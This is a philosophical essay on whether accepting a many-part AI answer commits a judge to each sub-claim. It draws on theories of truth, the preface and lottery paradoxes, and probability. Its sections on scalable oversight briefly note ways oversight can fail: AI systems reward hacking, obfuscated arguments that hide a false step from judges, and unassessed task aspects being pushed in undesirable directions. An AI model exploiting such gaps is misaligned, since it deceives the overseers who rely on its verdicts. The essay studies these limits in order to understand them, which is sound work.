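# Does endorsing a composite answer commit a judge to each of its sub-claims?

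## What a judge endorses when accepting an answer with many parts

A composite answer consists of, or rests on, several claims that could each be true or false on their own. Most long answers from AI systems are composite. A person who accepts one has usually checked a few of its claims, skimmed some others and never seen the rest, so it is not obvious how much of the answer their acceptance covers. Philosophers have debated closely related questions in logic and the theory of knowledge for decades. The question also matters in practice, because developers train AI systems on the verdicts of people and models that cannot examine everything they judge.

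Suppose an AI system writes a report on a drug, and a reviewer must accept it or send it back. The report contains twenty separate statements of fact, such as the usual dose, the year of approval and the half-life in the blood. It also contains the conclusion that most of 99 clinical trials favour the drug, and the statement that no journal has retracted any of the 99. The reviewer looks up four of the twenty facts, opens a handful of the trials, finds nothing wrong and accepts the report.

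The judge is whoever reviews the report, whether a person, a panel or another AI model. A sub-claim is any claim that the report contains or rests on. A judge endorses the report by accepting it as correct, which is possible without believing all of it. Giving a report a high mark does not necessarily mean endorsing it.

The twenty facts form a conjunction, which is true only if every one of them is. The conclusion about the trials is supported by 99 sub-claims of the form "trial 41 favours the drug", and needs only fifty of them to be true. The statement about retractions is a generalisation. It covers each of the 99 trials without naming any, so the judge can accept it without having seen the list. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "aggregator" for the rule that determines the truth of the whole from the truth of its sub-claims. Its examples are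 "all of them", which fits the twenty facts, and majority vote. The 99 trials are modelled on one of its cases, in which a statistical assumption counts as justified if a majority of the published papers are correct and support it.

The whole report is also a conjunction, since it is correct only if the twenty facts, the conclusion and the generalisation are all correct. Endorsing it could therefore commit a judge in stages, first to the conclusion about the trials and then, through that conclusion, to claims about single trials. The judge may be committed at the first stage but not at the second.

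### Four meanings of "committed to the parts"

Suppose statement 17 gives the drug's half-life, and the judge never looked at it. Someone who tells the judge "you are committed to statement 17" could mean only that statement 17 must be true if the report is correct. This is a relation between claims, so it holds whether or not anyone reads the report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* describes it as truth carrying over from a belief to its logical consequences.

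Saying that the judge ought to accept statement 17 goes a step further. Suppose the judge endorses the report and then learns that the half-life is wrong. The report's correctness still implies statement 17, but the sensible response is to withdraw the endorsement rather than accept a wrong half-life. The philosopher Gilbert Harman raised this objection to the principle that people ought to believe whatever their beliefs imply. The objection is a reason to understand commitment broadly, as what a judge must accept, defend or withdraw, given what the judge has endorsed.

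Whether the judge actually believes statement 17 is a psychological question. A judge who skipped it may sign the report without having any opinion about half-lives.

In the remaining sense, a judge is entitled to statement 17 if the judge has adequate grounds for it. Looking up four of the twenty facts may or may not supply those grounds. Presumably, a judge with adequate grounds for a conjunction has adequate grounds for each part. Alspector-Kelly, in *Epistemic Closure*, calls the version of this principle for knowledge "simplification closure". It holds that someone who knows "P and Q", and believes P because it follows, knows P. Robert Nozick denied this principle. On his theory, roughly, a person knows a claim only if they would not have believed it had it been false.

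Take the conjunction "the drug lowered blood pressure in trial 41, and nobody forged the trial's records". If it were false, the most likely reason would be that the drug did nothing, and the judge would have seen that in the data. But if someone had forged the records well, the judge would still have believed they were genuine. By Nozick's test, the judge therefore knows the conjunction but does not know that the records are genuine. Many philosophers find this very hard to accept, but it shows that even the simplest-looking step from whole to part has had serious opponents when the question is about knowledge rather than truth.

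### Distribution and agglomeration

Distribution is the step from endorsing the whole to endorsing each part. Agglomeration is the step from endorsing each part to endorsing the whole. Both are cases of a more general principle, closure under endorsement, which commits a judge to whatever follows from what the judge endorses. With a plain conjunction, the two steps are easy to confuse because both preserve truth. A conjunction of twenty statements is true if and only if each statement is true.

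When a judge is less than certain, confidence can be lost in going from the parts to the whole (agglomeration) but not in going from the whole to its parts (distribution). Suppose the judge is 95 per cent sure of each of the twenty facts, and that errors in them occur independently. The chance that all twenty are right is then 0.95 to the twentieth power, about 36 per cent. A judge who accepted the facts one at a time, each on good grounds, would have poor grounds for accepting that all of them are correct. But a judge who is 95 per cent sure of the whole conjunction must be at least 95 per cent sure of statement 17, since a conjunction cannot be more probable than any of its parts. Alspector-Kelly separates principles about inference from a single premise from principles about inference from several, and notes that the latter face worries that do not, at first sight, affect the former. Distribution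 is of the first kind because its only premise is the whole answer, while agglomeration is of the second because it needs a premise for each part.

The conclusion about the 99 trials behaves in almost the opposite way. Here distribution fails even as a matter of truth. If most of the trials favour the drug, up to 49 of them may not, so nothing follows about trial 41. Agglomeration, on the other hand, works better than it does for the facts. Suppose the AI system lists 66 trials as favourable and the judge is only 90 per cent sure of each listing, again with independent errors. The chance that at least fifty of the 66 listings are right is above 99.9 per cent. The judge then has better grounds for the conclusion than for any single trial behind it. (Independence is a generous assumption. If one misreading of the data affects many trials at once, the figure drops.)

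Distribution looks secure for the generalisation about retractions, because if no journal has retracted any of the 99 trials, none has retracted trial 41. Agglomeration has a small gap, because a judge who has checked trials one by one and found no retraction still needs to know that those are all the trials.

### Why judges of AI systems see only part of an answer

Scalable oversight is the effort to supervise AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) ask whether a limited overseer with far fewer resources can evaluate and steer a more capable system. Researchers cite drug research as one reason to pursue it. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2, gives the example of asking a model to propose molecules against a new disease, and notes that the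 proposals would be pretty useless if they were unreliable and nobody knew why the model had made them.

One proposed method is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge weaker than either system reads the exchange and names a winner. Only one side can win, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. The judge sees little of the answer because a debate follows a single line of argument. The full tree of relevant points and counterpoints is too large to show anyone, but Irving and colleagues argue that one path through it is evidence about the whole, provided that strong opponents chose the path. When the answer is long, such as a hundred-page summary, the debaters likewise reveal only small pieces of it. Their method for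 checking a count of prime numbers can also be applied to the drug report. One debater claims that sixty of the 99 trials favour the drug, and gives separate counts for the first fifty and the other 49. The opponent points to the group with the wrong count, the first debater splits that group again, and after at most seven splits the two disagree about one trial. The judge then only has to check the sums and read that trial.

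Recursive reward modelling gives the judge assistants instead of opponents. In ordinary reward modelling, a person grades an AI system's outputs, a separate model learns to predict the grades, and the system trains on the predictions. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed repeating this procedure in layers for work that a person cannot grade alone. Systems that have already learned narrower tasks this way help the person grade the next, more capable system. For the drug report, one helper might compare the twenty facts with their sources, another might summarise the 99 trials, and a third might look for retraction notices. The judge reads their results and gives a grade. With every layer the person does a smaller share of the work and, as Leike and colleagues put it, leaves more of the details for automated systems to fill in. They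 warn that the divided work must still cover every aspect of the task, because the new system may take any aspect that nobody assesses in an undesirable direction. They leave open whether the helpers' mistakes grow or shrink from one layer to the next.

The judge in a debate records that one debater won, and the judge in recursive reward modelling records that the report deserves a certain grade. Neither judge simply declares the report correct. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a person who judges a debate assesses the arguments and not the underlying task, while recursive reward modelling hands parts of the judgement itself to learned evaluators. We need an argument to conclude from either verdict that the judge endorses the report, and a further argument to conclude that the judge endorses statement 17.

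### What happens to the verdict

If a verdict decided only whether one report goes out, an unexamined error would affect only that report. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study this simpler situation, in which a user must accept or reject a finished answer after a few checks. In their example, an organiser tests the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts by checking one requirement at random. If there are J requirements, the check exposes a faulty schedule with probability at least 1/J. Likewise, if a journal has retracted exactly one of the 99 trials, a judge who looks up ten at random will find it about one time in ten. Finding no retraction among those ten is therefore weak evidence that none of the 99 was retracted, but the judge can calculate how weak it is.

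Zhang and colleagues observe that much of the work on scalable oversight uses verdicts to produce training signals. The verdict becomes a reward for the AI system, often a single number for a long answer, and training makes the system more likely to produce answers like those that earned high rewards. This also reinforces whatever those answers said about the trials nobody opened. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a set-up in which a judge who is 75 per cent confident in one side gives that debater a small positive reward and its opponent a small negative one. Irving and colleagues add two steps that would give each human verdict more influence. They suggest training models to predict the human judge's decisions, so that most debates need no human, and they note that after training the system can simply state its answer without a debate.

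Using debate to reward models is no longer only a proposal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines debate as a way of labelling rewards, and asks whether a weaker judge labels a stronger model's answer better after hearing a critic. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models with debate on mathematical problems, but measured the accuracy of only their final answers. The paper notes that a model could reach a correct answer by flawed reasoning, so even a rise in correct answers would not show that the intermediate claims were correct. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that existing theoretical work asks whether a debate can certify an answer, but ignores how to ensure that a model learns the right function from such debates.

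A correct verdict does not determine which arguments support it either. Holland and colleagues point out that debaters can often choose among several sets of correct arguments, any of which would win. A judge who finds no fault may still have accepted a false step, because some arguments, called obfuscated arguments, contain one that neither side can efficiently locate. An answer can also score high on a rubric, a list of grading criteria, while failing one of the criteria.

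### The main positions

According to the disquotational account, there is nothing more to truth than the pattern "'p' is true if and only if p", so calling the drug report true is a short way of asserting everything in it. On this account, a judge who calls the report true has endorsed statement 17 and every instance of the claim about retractions, including those the judge hasn't seen.

Some philosophers argue from human fallibility that a judge with good reason to expect a mistake somewhere is not committed to everything that follows from the claims they accept. The judge may accept each of twenty claims in an answer and still not accept that all twenty are correct.

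Others treat commitment as something a judge takes on without having to believe each part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version for assertion, in which speakers are "committed to standing by" the consequences of what they assert, or must retract when they cannot meet a challenge.

Another view is that the judge's commitment depends on the aggregator that combines the parts and on the question the judge had to decide. On this view, accepting the twenty facts commits the judge to statement 17, but accepting the majority conclusion does not commit the judge to the result of any particular trial. Naming the winner of a debate may not commit the judge to any claim that the debate did not examine.

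## The case that calling an answer true endorses every part of it

The argument that a judge endorses every part of an answer needs some basic logic and one principle about the word "true". The principle is the disquotational account's pattern, "'p' is true if and only if p", which philosophers call the equivalence schema. Replacing p with a statement gives an instance, such as "'The half-life is 12 hours' is true if and only if the half-life is 12 hours". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) groups the disquotational account with several others as "deflationism", because they all treat such instances as a complete account of truth. Other philosophers hold that truth consists in correspondence to the facts, or in coherence with a set of beliefs. They agree that the schema is informative about truth, but they also want to explain why its instances hold.

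### What a judge does by saying "that is true"

Suppose an AI system tells a judge that a drug's half-life is 12 hours, and the judge replies, "That is true." Frank Ramsey gave the simplest account of such a reply. In his contribution to the symposium *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927), he argued that someone who calls it true that Caesar was murdered asserts only that Caesar was murdered, and adds the rest for emphasis or style. By the same reasoning, the judge has asserted only that the half-life is 12 hours. Ramsey found "he is always right" harder to analyse because it doesn't state the claims that could be asserted in its place. He read it as "for every p, if he asserts p, then p".

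Even if "true" adds nothing to a sentence, speakers still need the word. W. V. O. Quine explained it as a device of disquotation, which cancels the quotation marks around a sentence. He wrote, in a line that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, "By calling the sentence true, we call snow white." A judge who calls the sentence about the half-life true is therefore talking about the drug. The judge could just repeat that sentence, but "true" is useful when there are too many sentences to repeat, or when the speaker can identify them only by a description such as "everything in the appendix".

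In *Truth*, Horwich (1998) defends minimalism, which he considers the best version of this idea. He applies "true" to propositions, the contents that different sentences can share, and allows that truth is a property of them, but one with no underlying nature to discover. On his view the judge has described a proposition, and the claim about the half-life follows because the relevant instance of the schema is an axiom of his theory. Minimalism is convenient for judges who read an answer in translation or in summary, since a proposition stays the same when the wording changes.

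Grover, Camp and Belnap (1975), in *A Prosentential Theory of Truth*, treat "that is true" as a prosentence, which stands in for a sentence as "she" stands in for "Mary". It takes all its content from an earlier sentence, its antecedent, so on their view the judge asserts what the AI system's sentence expressed and does not describe anything. They think the phrase also serves to acknowledge the earlier speaker. If Mary remarks that snow is white and John answers "Snow is white", he may sound as though he thought of it himself. By answering "That is true", he acknowledges that Mary said it first and so, as they put it, avoids the charge of plagiarism. This account fits judges well, since a verdict always responds to someone else's answer.

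On all four accounts, a judge who calls the statement true is committed to the half-life it gives. For Ramsey, Quine and the prosentential theorists, the judge has in effect asserted that half-life. For Horwich, the commitment requires one further step, which the axiom supplies.

### From the whole answer to each part

Let R be a report made of two statements: A, that the drug's half-life is 12 hours, and B, that regulators approved the drug in 2019. The derivation of distribution is as follows.

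1. R is true. (The judge accepts the report.)
2. R is the statement "A and B". (This is what the report contains.)
3. So "A and B" is true. (From 1 and 2.)
4. "A and B" is true if and only if A and B. (An instance of the schema.)
5. So A and B. (From 3 and 4.)
6. So A. (From 5, by the logic of "and".)
7. "A" is true if and only if A. (Another instance of the schema.)
8. So "A" is true. (From 6 and 7.)

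Line 5 of the schema removes the word "true", and line 8 restores it. Only line 6 separates one part from the other, and that step would be just as valid in a language without the word "true". The same steps apply to a report with twenty statements, but with a longer conjunction.

The derivation also works on the weakest reading of "if and only if", on which the two sides are merely both true or both false. Deflationists usually claim more than that. Horwich holds that the two sides necessarily have the same truth value, and others hold that they have the same meaning or convey the same thing. A correspondence theorist can also accept every line. The case for distribution is therefore stronger than the case for deflationism, because it would survive if deflationism turned out to be wrong. Deflationism adds an explanation of why the judge cannot fall back on a weaker reading of line 1. If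 calling R true does no more than assert R, the judge cannot call the report true without committing to its contents.

Incurvati and Schlöder, in *Inferential Deflationism*, describe the resulting obligation in conversational terms. Someone committed to "A and B" who is asked about A must either accept A or admit a mistake and withdraw "A and B". The judge need not have noticed the commitment to A beforehand, because infinitely many statements follow from any one statement and nobody could keep track of them all. The derivation rules out only continuing to call the report true while refusing to accept statement A.

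When an answer contains words such as "I" or "here", the derivation should start from what each sentence expressed in its original setting. Grover and colleagues give the example of John, who confesses "I am greedy", and Mary, who answers "That's true". Mary has called John greedy, not herself. In the same way, if an AI system's answer includes "I opened every reference", a judge who calls the answer true endorses the claim that the system opened them. Simply removing the quotation marks would turn this into a claim that the judge opened them.

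### Endorsing statements the judge has never read

A blind endorsement covers claims that the judge has not seen or cannot list. Its derivation is shorter.

1. Everything in the report is true.
2. Statement A is in the report.
3. So "A" is true. (From 1 and 2.)
4. "A" is true if and only if A. (An instance of the schema.)
5. So A. (From 3 and 4.)

Neither premise is about what the judge has read. The first is the endorsement itself, which the judge must be willing to make outright, because individual instances of the schema do not prove generalisations. The second is that the report contains A. The endorsement therefore covers A whether or not the judge has read it.

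Incurvati and Schlöder give an example of a speaker who is committed to a claim without having evidence for it. The speaker knows that Thomas writes one true sentence on his whiteboard every day, and so has good evidence for "the sentence on Thomas's whiteboard is true". Today's sentence is "it is raining", but the speaker hasn't seen the board and has no evidence about the weather. Yet once someone reads out the board, the speaker has to concede that it is raining or take back the claim about Thomas. On their account, this is because a speaker's evidence depends on what the speaker knows, while commitments can also depend on facts the speaker doesn't know, such as which sentence is on the board. A judge who trusts an AI system because of its record is in much the same position. The record may be a good reason to call today's report true without giving the judge any evidence about half-lives.

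How strictly a blind endorsement commits the judge depends partly on how one reads "everything". On Ramsey's pattern, "everything John said is true" means "for every p, if John said that p, then p". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prosentential Theory of Truth* points out an awkward result. Even if John complained only about high prices, the sentence's content includes "if John said that prices are too low, then prices are too low", along with countless other conditionals about things he never said. Prosentential theorists now follow a proposal by Nuel Belnap, on which the speaker asserts p on condition that John said it, so the content is the conjunction of only the things John did say. This reading is stricter for the judge, because any statement A that John made is already part of what the judge asserted, and learning that John said A only reveals this. On Ramsey's pattern,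 the judge asserts a conditional about A and needs the further premise that John said A to reach A itself.

Some deflationary accounts handle blind endorsement better than others. Horisk (2005), in *What Should Deflationism Be When It Grows Up?*, tests them on "Boyle's Law is true", spoken by someone who may not remember the law. Under minimalism, the law follows from this remark once we add which proposition is Boyle's Law and the axiom for that proposition. The disquotational account of Quine and his successors instead treats the remark as shorthand for an endless disjunction: either Boyle's Law is "the product of pressure and volume is constant for an ideal gas" and that product is constant, or Boyle's Law is "grass is green" and grass is green, and so on. Learning which sentence is Boyle's Law establishes the first half of the first option, but the second half, which is the law itself,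 follows only if the other options are ruled out. Horisk argues that ruling them out takes an extra premise, which the disquotationalist can't simply assume because "Boyle's Law" applies to several differently worded sentences.

This objection is stronger against a theory of truth than against the claim about judges. Statement 17 of a saved report is a particular string of words, so anyone can add the premise that it is that sentence and no other. Horisk also grants that the disquotational account may work for remarks of the form "everything Washington says is true", and most blind endorsements of a report take that form.

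The "yes" position is harder to defend when the judge couldn't understand the statement even after reading it. Bar-On and Simmons, in *Deflationism*, imagine someone who speaks no Russian but trusts Dmitri, and who says "What Dmitri says is true" with apparent understanding. If understanding that remark just meant understanding Dmitri's words, the speaker would not understand their own endorsement. Many judges of technical answers are in this position with at least a few sentences. The most natural response is to separate what the judge can explain from what the judge is accountable for. Under Incurvati and Schlöder's test, the speaker must still accept Dmitri's claim or withdraw the endorsement when a translator reports what he said.

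### Where the derivation stops

The first derivation depends on line 6, which works only when the sub-claims are joined by "and". Suppose the report states instead that the half-life is 12 hours or the manufacturer's label is out of date. The judge can still use the schema to remove the word "true" and get "A or B", but neither A nor B follows from that. Similarly, a judge who endorses "if the patient has kidney disease, the half-life doubles" accepts a link between two claims, but may have no view on whether any patient has kidney disease. The derivation also stops at line 6 for the conclusion that most of the 99 trials favour the drug.

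Blind endorsement likewise covers only what the report asserts. The sentence "the patient has kidney disease" appears in the report as part of the conditional, but the report does not assert it. If "statement A is in the report" meant only that the words appear there, a judge who called everything in the report true would be endorsing every hypothesis it considers and every opposing claim it quotes. The second premise therefore has to mean that the report itself asserts A.

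The derivation also does not cover evidence that the answer relies on but does not state. If the system consulted a database and reported only its conclusion, a judge who calls that conclusion true does not endorse the database. But if the system also attached the database entries as an appendix and presented them as correct, and the judge accepted the appendix as well, each entry becomes another conjunct that the judge has endorsed.

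### "True" as a way of performing an endorsement

P. F. Strawson proposed in 1949 that people call a statement true mainly to agree with it, confirm it or grant it. The encyclopedia entry *Performative Theory of Truth* compares this to saying "Ditto" after someone else's statement, which does not make a further statement about it. Bar-On and Simmons note that A. J. Ayer had earlier held a similar view, writing that "true" and "false" work as marks of assertion and denial.

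The performative view suits a judge who ticks a box marked "correct", but it weakens the case for distribution in one respect. Nothing can be derived from a tick, because it is an act rather than a premise. So when a judge endorses a whole report, it remains open whether the judge has also endorsed each of its twenty statements. On Ramsey's account, this question does not arise, because the verdict is itself a claim and logic applies to it directly. A performative theorist needs an additional rule, such as "whoever endorses 'A and B' is answerable for A". This rule is very plausible, but it is about endorsement and does not follow from the meaning of "true".

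The best-known objection to the view comes from Peter Geach. According to Wright's *Response to Commentators* (1996), Strawson's theory was among the main targets of Geach's 1965 paper "Assertion". People often use "true" without endorsing anything. A doctor who says "If the report is true, we should halve the dose" has not accepted the report, and may be about to reject it. But nobody can say "If ditto, we should halve the dose". The objection also applies to simple reasoning. From "if the report is true, we should halve the dose" and "the report is true", it follows that we should halve the dose. This holds only if "the report is true" makes the same contribution in both places. If it performs an endorsement when it stands alone and does something else after "if", the argument relies on an ambiguity, like an argument that switches between two senses of "bank".

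Ramsey and the prosentential theorists don't have this difficulty. For them, "if that is true" amounts to "if the half-life is 12 hours", and someone who says that isn't endorsing anything. Strawson seems to have seen the advantage. In 3:16 AM's *Strawson on Truth and Belief*, a former colleague recalls that Strawson gave up the performative theory in the mid-1950s and afterwards presented himself as having adopted Ramsey's account.

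Incurvati and Schlöder try to keep what was right in Strawson's idea. They explain "true" by two rules. Anyone who asserts A may go on to assert "'A' is true", and anyone who asserts "'A' is true" may go on to assert A. By asserting the conditional, the doctor does not yet endorse anything, but is committed to halving the dose if he or she comes to endorse the report. The rules guarantee that commitment passes from one line of an argument to the next, but not that evidence does, as the whiteboard example shows. Incurvati and Schlöder therefore bar the rules from certain arguments that start from a supposition, and this restriction also blocks the paradox of the sentence "This sentence is not true". The derivation of distribution survives the restriction because it starts from a report that the judge has accepted, not from a supposition, and applies the rules only to statements to which the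 judge is already committed.

### Wright's argument from negation

Crispin Wright objects instead that anyone who explains "true" by the equivalence schema has already given up the idea that the word is merely a device of endorsement. He begins with negation. The schema yields both "'not-P' is true if and only if not-P" and "'P' is not true if and only if not-P". Together these give what Wright calls the Negation Equivalence: "not-P" is true if and only if "P" is not true.

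If "true" is replaced with "warranted", meaning that someone has adequate grounds, the result is that there are grounds for not-P whenever there are no grounds for P. This is wrong. A judge who never looked up the half-life has no grounds for "the half-life is 12 hours", but that doesn't give the judge grounds for "the half-life is not 12 hours". Wright calls this a neutral state of information. Wherever such states are possible, truth and warrant can differ.

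Wright argues that "true" works as a standard for accepting statements, because reason to think a statement true is always reason to accept it. Truth and warrant behave differently under negation, so they are different standards. A statement can therefore meet or fail the standard of truth independently of anyone's grounds for it. Wright concludes that meeting this standard must consist in something, which deflationists deny.

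Ian Rumfitt replied that deflationists could recognize separate grounds for denying P, which he calls an anti-warrant, as well as grounds for asserting it. "P is not true" would register an anti-warrant, and the Negation Equivalence would no longer seem to require any standard beyond justified assertion and justified denial. Wright answers that the problem returns. If we negate both sides of the equivalence and read "not true" as "anti-warranted", it follows that someone who has no grounds for denying P must have grounds for denying not-P. Wright's answer looks right, because the judge who never looked up the half-life is a counterexample to this too, with no grounds for denying either P or not-P.

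Hartry Field and Paul Horwich responded differently, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Field agrees with Wright that "true" can express a standard beyond warrant, but does not see this as a threat. For example, one rule is that a judge who accepts "the half-life is 12 hours" when it is not 12 hours has made an error. This rule concerns half-lives and does not contain the word "true". There is a similar rule for the year of approval, and for every other statement a judge might accept. Nobody could list them all, so we say that judges should accept only what is true. Horwich also argued that "true" is used here, as usual, to generalise. Wright replies that they have missed his point, which is that a standard of this kind has to mark a real property. He never denied that the schema can account for the standard.

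Field and Horwich have the stronger argument where judges are concerned. Their list of rules needs no theory of what truth consists in to explain how a careful judge with good grounds can still be wrong. The derivation of distribution doesn't depend on whether truth is also a substantial property, since Wright accepts the schema too.

Wright's observation about negation matters more here than his conclusion. If statement A is not true, its negation is, but a judge who does not endorse A has not endorsed its negation. Incurvati and Schlöder accordingly distinguish a strong rejection, which amounts to asserting the negation, from a weak one, which only makes clear that the speaker is not committing to the claim. A judge who sends the drug report back because the sources were unavailable has rejected it weakly and taken no position on any fact in it. Even a judge who rejects the report strongly,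 sure that it contains an error, need not call any particular statement in it false, because "It is not the case that A and B" is true if either one is false.

"Or" shows the same difference. The schema and ordinary logic imply that "A or B" is true if and only if "A" is true or "B" is true. This principle becomes false if "the judge endorses" replaces "is true". Incurvati and Schlöder mention someone who, asked whether X will win an election, answers, "No! X or Y will win." This speaker has evidence that one of the two will win, but none that favours either. A report might state that trial 12 produced impossible blood readings, so either the laboratory mislabelled the samples or its equipment was faulty. A judge can endorse that statement without endorsing either explanation. If someone later shows that the equipment worked, the judge must accept that the laboratory mislabelled the samples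 or withdraw the endorsement.

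## The case that a fallible judge is not bound by what follows

Anyone who has reviewed enough reports has let mistakes through and can expect to do it again. Suppose such a judge checks and accepts twenty statements one at a time. If endorsing statements commits a judge to everything that follows from them together, this judge is committed to the claim that all twenty are correct, although experience suggests that one of them probably isn't. Defenders of the "no" position hold that judges who know they are fallible can stand by each statement they have accepted without being committed to everything that follows from the whole set.

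The best-known arguments for this position, the preface paradox and the lottery paradox, are arguments against agglomeration. They don't justify a judge in endorsing a whole report but rejecting one part of it. That requires an argument against distribution, and the arguments of that kind are about evidence and knowledge.

### The author who expects mistakes

Academic authors often thank their colleagues in a preface and then take responsibility for any errors that remain. Some go further and say there are errors. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, quotes a mathematics textbook whose author absolves his advisers of the "errors and shortcomings to be found herein". Makinson thinks such admissions are often sincere, and reasonable too.

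Suppose a book makes n statements, and its author believes each one. Readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, whose statements the author had also believed, so the author expects at least one statement in the new book to be false. All of these beliefs seem rational, yet they cannot all be true. Makinson adds that the author believes outright that the book contains an error, so the puzzle doesn't depend on words like "may" or "might", as it does when someone says "I believe there is a train at 10.15, but I could be wrong".

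The author comes to believe both a claim and its negation only by agglomeration, that is, by joining all the book's statements into one long conjunction. If the statements are independent of one another, any n of the author's n + 1 beliefs could be true together.

Makinson tentatively answers that "it is rational to believe these things" can mean either that each belief is rational or that the set of them is. The example shows only that each belief is rational. He accepts that the set is then not rational, and that the author would have to change some of the beliefs to make it so. But it is hard to see which change would be an improvement. Giving up the preface means ignoring a record of errors. Giving up only the fifth statement is worse, because the remaining beliefs then imply that the fifth statement is the false one, and the author has no evidence of that. Giving up the whole book would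 sacrifice many true beliefs to avoid one or two false ones. Dropping agglomeration begins to seem a smaller loss than any of these.

### One retracted trial among 99

By 1961, the philosopher Henry Kyburg had already rejected the rule that anyone who accepts two claims must accept their conjunction, because of a puzzle about lotteries. He returned to the subject in a later essay, "Conjunctivitis". The same puzzle can arise with the drug report. Suppose the judge learns that a journal has retracted exactly one of the report's 99 trials, but not which one. Each trial then has a 98 in 99 chance, about 99 per cent, of being in good standing. A judge who accepts whatever is at least 98 per cent likely will accept, of each trial, that no journal has retracted it. Together, those 99 claims amount to the claim that no journal has retracted any of the trials, which the judge knows is false. Kyburg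 kept the threshold for accepting a claim and gave up the rule about conjunctions.

A stricter threshold doesn't help, because a large enough lottery creates the same problem for any threshold short of certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Closure Principle* concludes that closure of justified belief applies to what follows from a single claim. Someone may be justified in believing each of several claims without being justified in believing their conjunction.

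The lottery threatens agglomeration less when the question is about knowledge. Many philosophers deny that people know their ticket will lose, however long the odds, because nothing has settled the matter. If the judge likewise doesn't know that trial 41 is in good standing, then this is not a case where the judge knows all 99 claims but not their conjunction. The encyclopedia contrasts believing that nobody has stolen your car because of crime statistics with believing it because you have just parked the car in your garage. A judge who relies on the rarity of retractions has the statistical kind of reason, while a judge who looked up trial 41 in a list of retractions has a reason more like having just parked the car.

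### How confidence falls as an answer gets longer

If an answer contains twenty statements, the chance that all of them are right depends on how sure the judge is of each one and on whether errors tend to occur together.

| Confidence in each statement | Chance that all twenty are right, if errors are independent | Lowest possible chance that all twenty are right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0% |
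| 99% | 82% | 80% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 90% |

The last column assumes nothing about independence. The chance that at least one statement is wrong cannot exceed the sum of the twenty separate chances, and at 99 per cent confidence that sum is 20 × 0.01 = 0.20. At 95 per cent the sum is 1, so the chance that all twenty are right could be zero. In the worst case, exactly one statement is wrong and each is equally likely to be the one, as in a lottery with twenty tickets. The judge is then 95 per cent sure of each statement and certain that they are not all right. In the best case, the errors all occur together, perhaps because the AI system opened the file for the wrong drug, and the chance that everything is right stays at 95 per cent.

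On a threshold view, a judge may endorse any claim that is probable enough, say at least 90 per cent. If 45 independent statements are each 95 per cent probable, the chance that at least one is wrong is just over 90 per cent. The judge may then endorse every statement and also endorse the claim that at least one is wrong, as Makinson's author does.

On this view, distribution always holds as long as the threshold stays the same. A conjunction is never more probable than any of its parts, so statement 17 meets any threshold that the report meets. The same is true of anything else that follows from a single endorsed claim. A judge's fallibility therefore doesn't justify accepting the conjunction while refusing to accept one of its parts.

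It is, however, a good reason not to accept the conjunction in the first place. To be 90 per cent sure of all twenty statements, a judge has to be about 99.5 per cent sure of each, and a reviewer who looked up four of them seldom is. So a judge who passes a long report as "reliable" is usually endorsing something weaker than the conjunction, perhaps that at least eighteen of the twenty statements are right. That has a probability of about 92 per cent if each statement has 95 per cent and errors are independent. It doesn't imply that statement 17 is right, though the judge may be confident of statement 17 on separate grounds. Someone who signs "everything in this report is correct" has endorsed the conjunction itself, and so can't avoid commitment to statement 17 in this way.

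Distribution could fail if the judge applied a stricter threshold to one statement than to the whole report. A judge might require 90 per cent confidence in the report but 99 per cent in the dose it gives, since a wrong dose can kill. The report could then pass while the dose did not. Contextualist philosophers, including David Lewis, Stewart Cohen and Keith DeRose, hold that the standards for knowledge vary with context, and that closure holds within each context but not across contexts. The same reply applies here, because the report includes the dose and so also fails the standard that the judge applies to the dose.

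### Evidence for the whole that does not support a part

If someone draws a card from a standard pack and says only that it is black, the chance that it is the ace of spades doubles, from 1/52 to 1/26. The chance that it is an ace stays at 1/13, since it was 4/52 and is now 2/26. "It is the ace of spades" is equivalent to the conjunction "it is an ace and it is a spade", so the evidence has supported a conjunction without supporting one of its conjuncts. Evidence that supports a conjunction can even count against a conjunct. If we learn that the card is black and is not the ace of clubs, the chance of the ace of spades rises from 1/52 to 1/25, but the chance of an ace falls from 1/13 to 1/25.

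Support in this sense is incremental, meaning that evidence supports a claim if it raises the claim's probability, whether or not the resulting probability is high. Spot checks often support a report in this way. Suppose the judge is 95 per cent sure of each of the twenty statements, with independent errors, then looks up four and finds them right. The chance that the whole report is correct rises from 36 to 44 per cent, because only sixteen statements could still be wrong. Statement 17, which the judge did not check, is still 95 per cent likely to be correct. The judge can therefore truthfully say that the checks support the report, but not that they support statement 17.

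Checking some statements does give the judge evidence about unread ones if the results indicate how reliable the source is. Suppose the judge thinks the AI system is equally likely to be careful, with 99 per cent of its statements right, or careless, with 80 per cent right. Statement 17, which is unread, then has an 89.5 per cent chance of being right. If the judge checks four other statements and finds them all right, the chance that the system is careful rises to about 70 per cent, and the chance that statement 17 is right rises to about 93 per cent.

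The card example contradicts the principle that evidence for a claim is also evidence for whatever the claim implies. Peter Klein argued in 1981 that closure of justified belief doesn't need this principle. He held that if our total evidence justifies believing a claim, the claim itself can be our reason for believing its consequences, and that any good evidence against a consequence would also have counted against the claim. The probabilities support his view. A 1 in 26 chance is too low to justify believing that the card is the ace of spades. Once the evidence makes the conjunction probable enough to believe, each conjunct is at least as probable, regardless of where its support came from.

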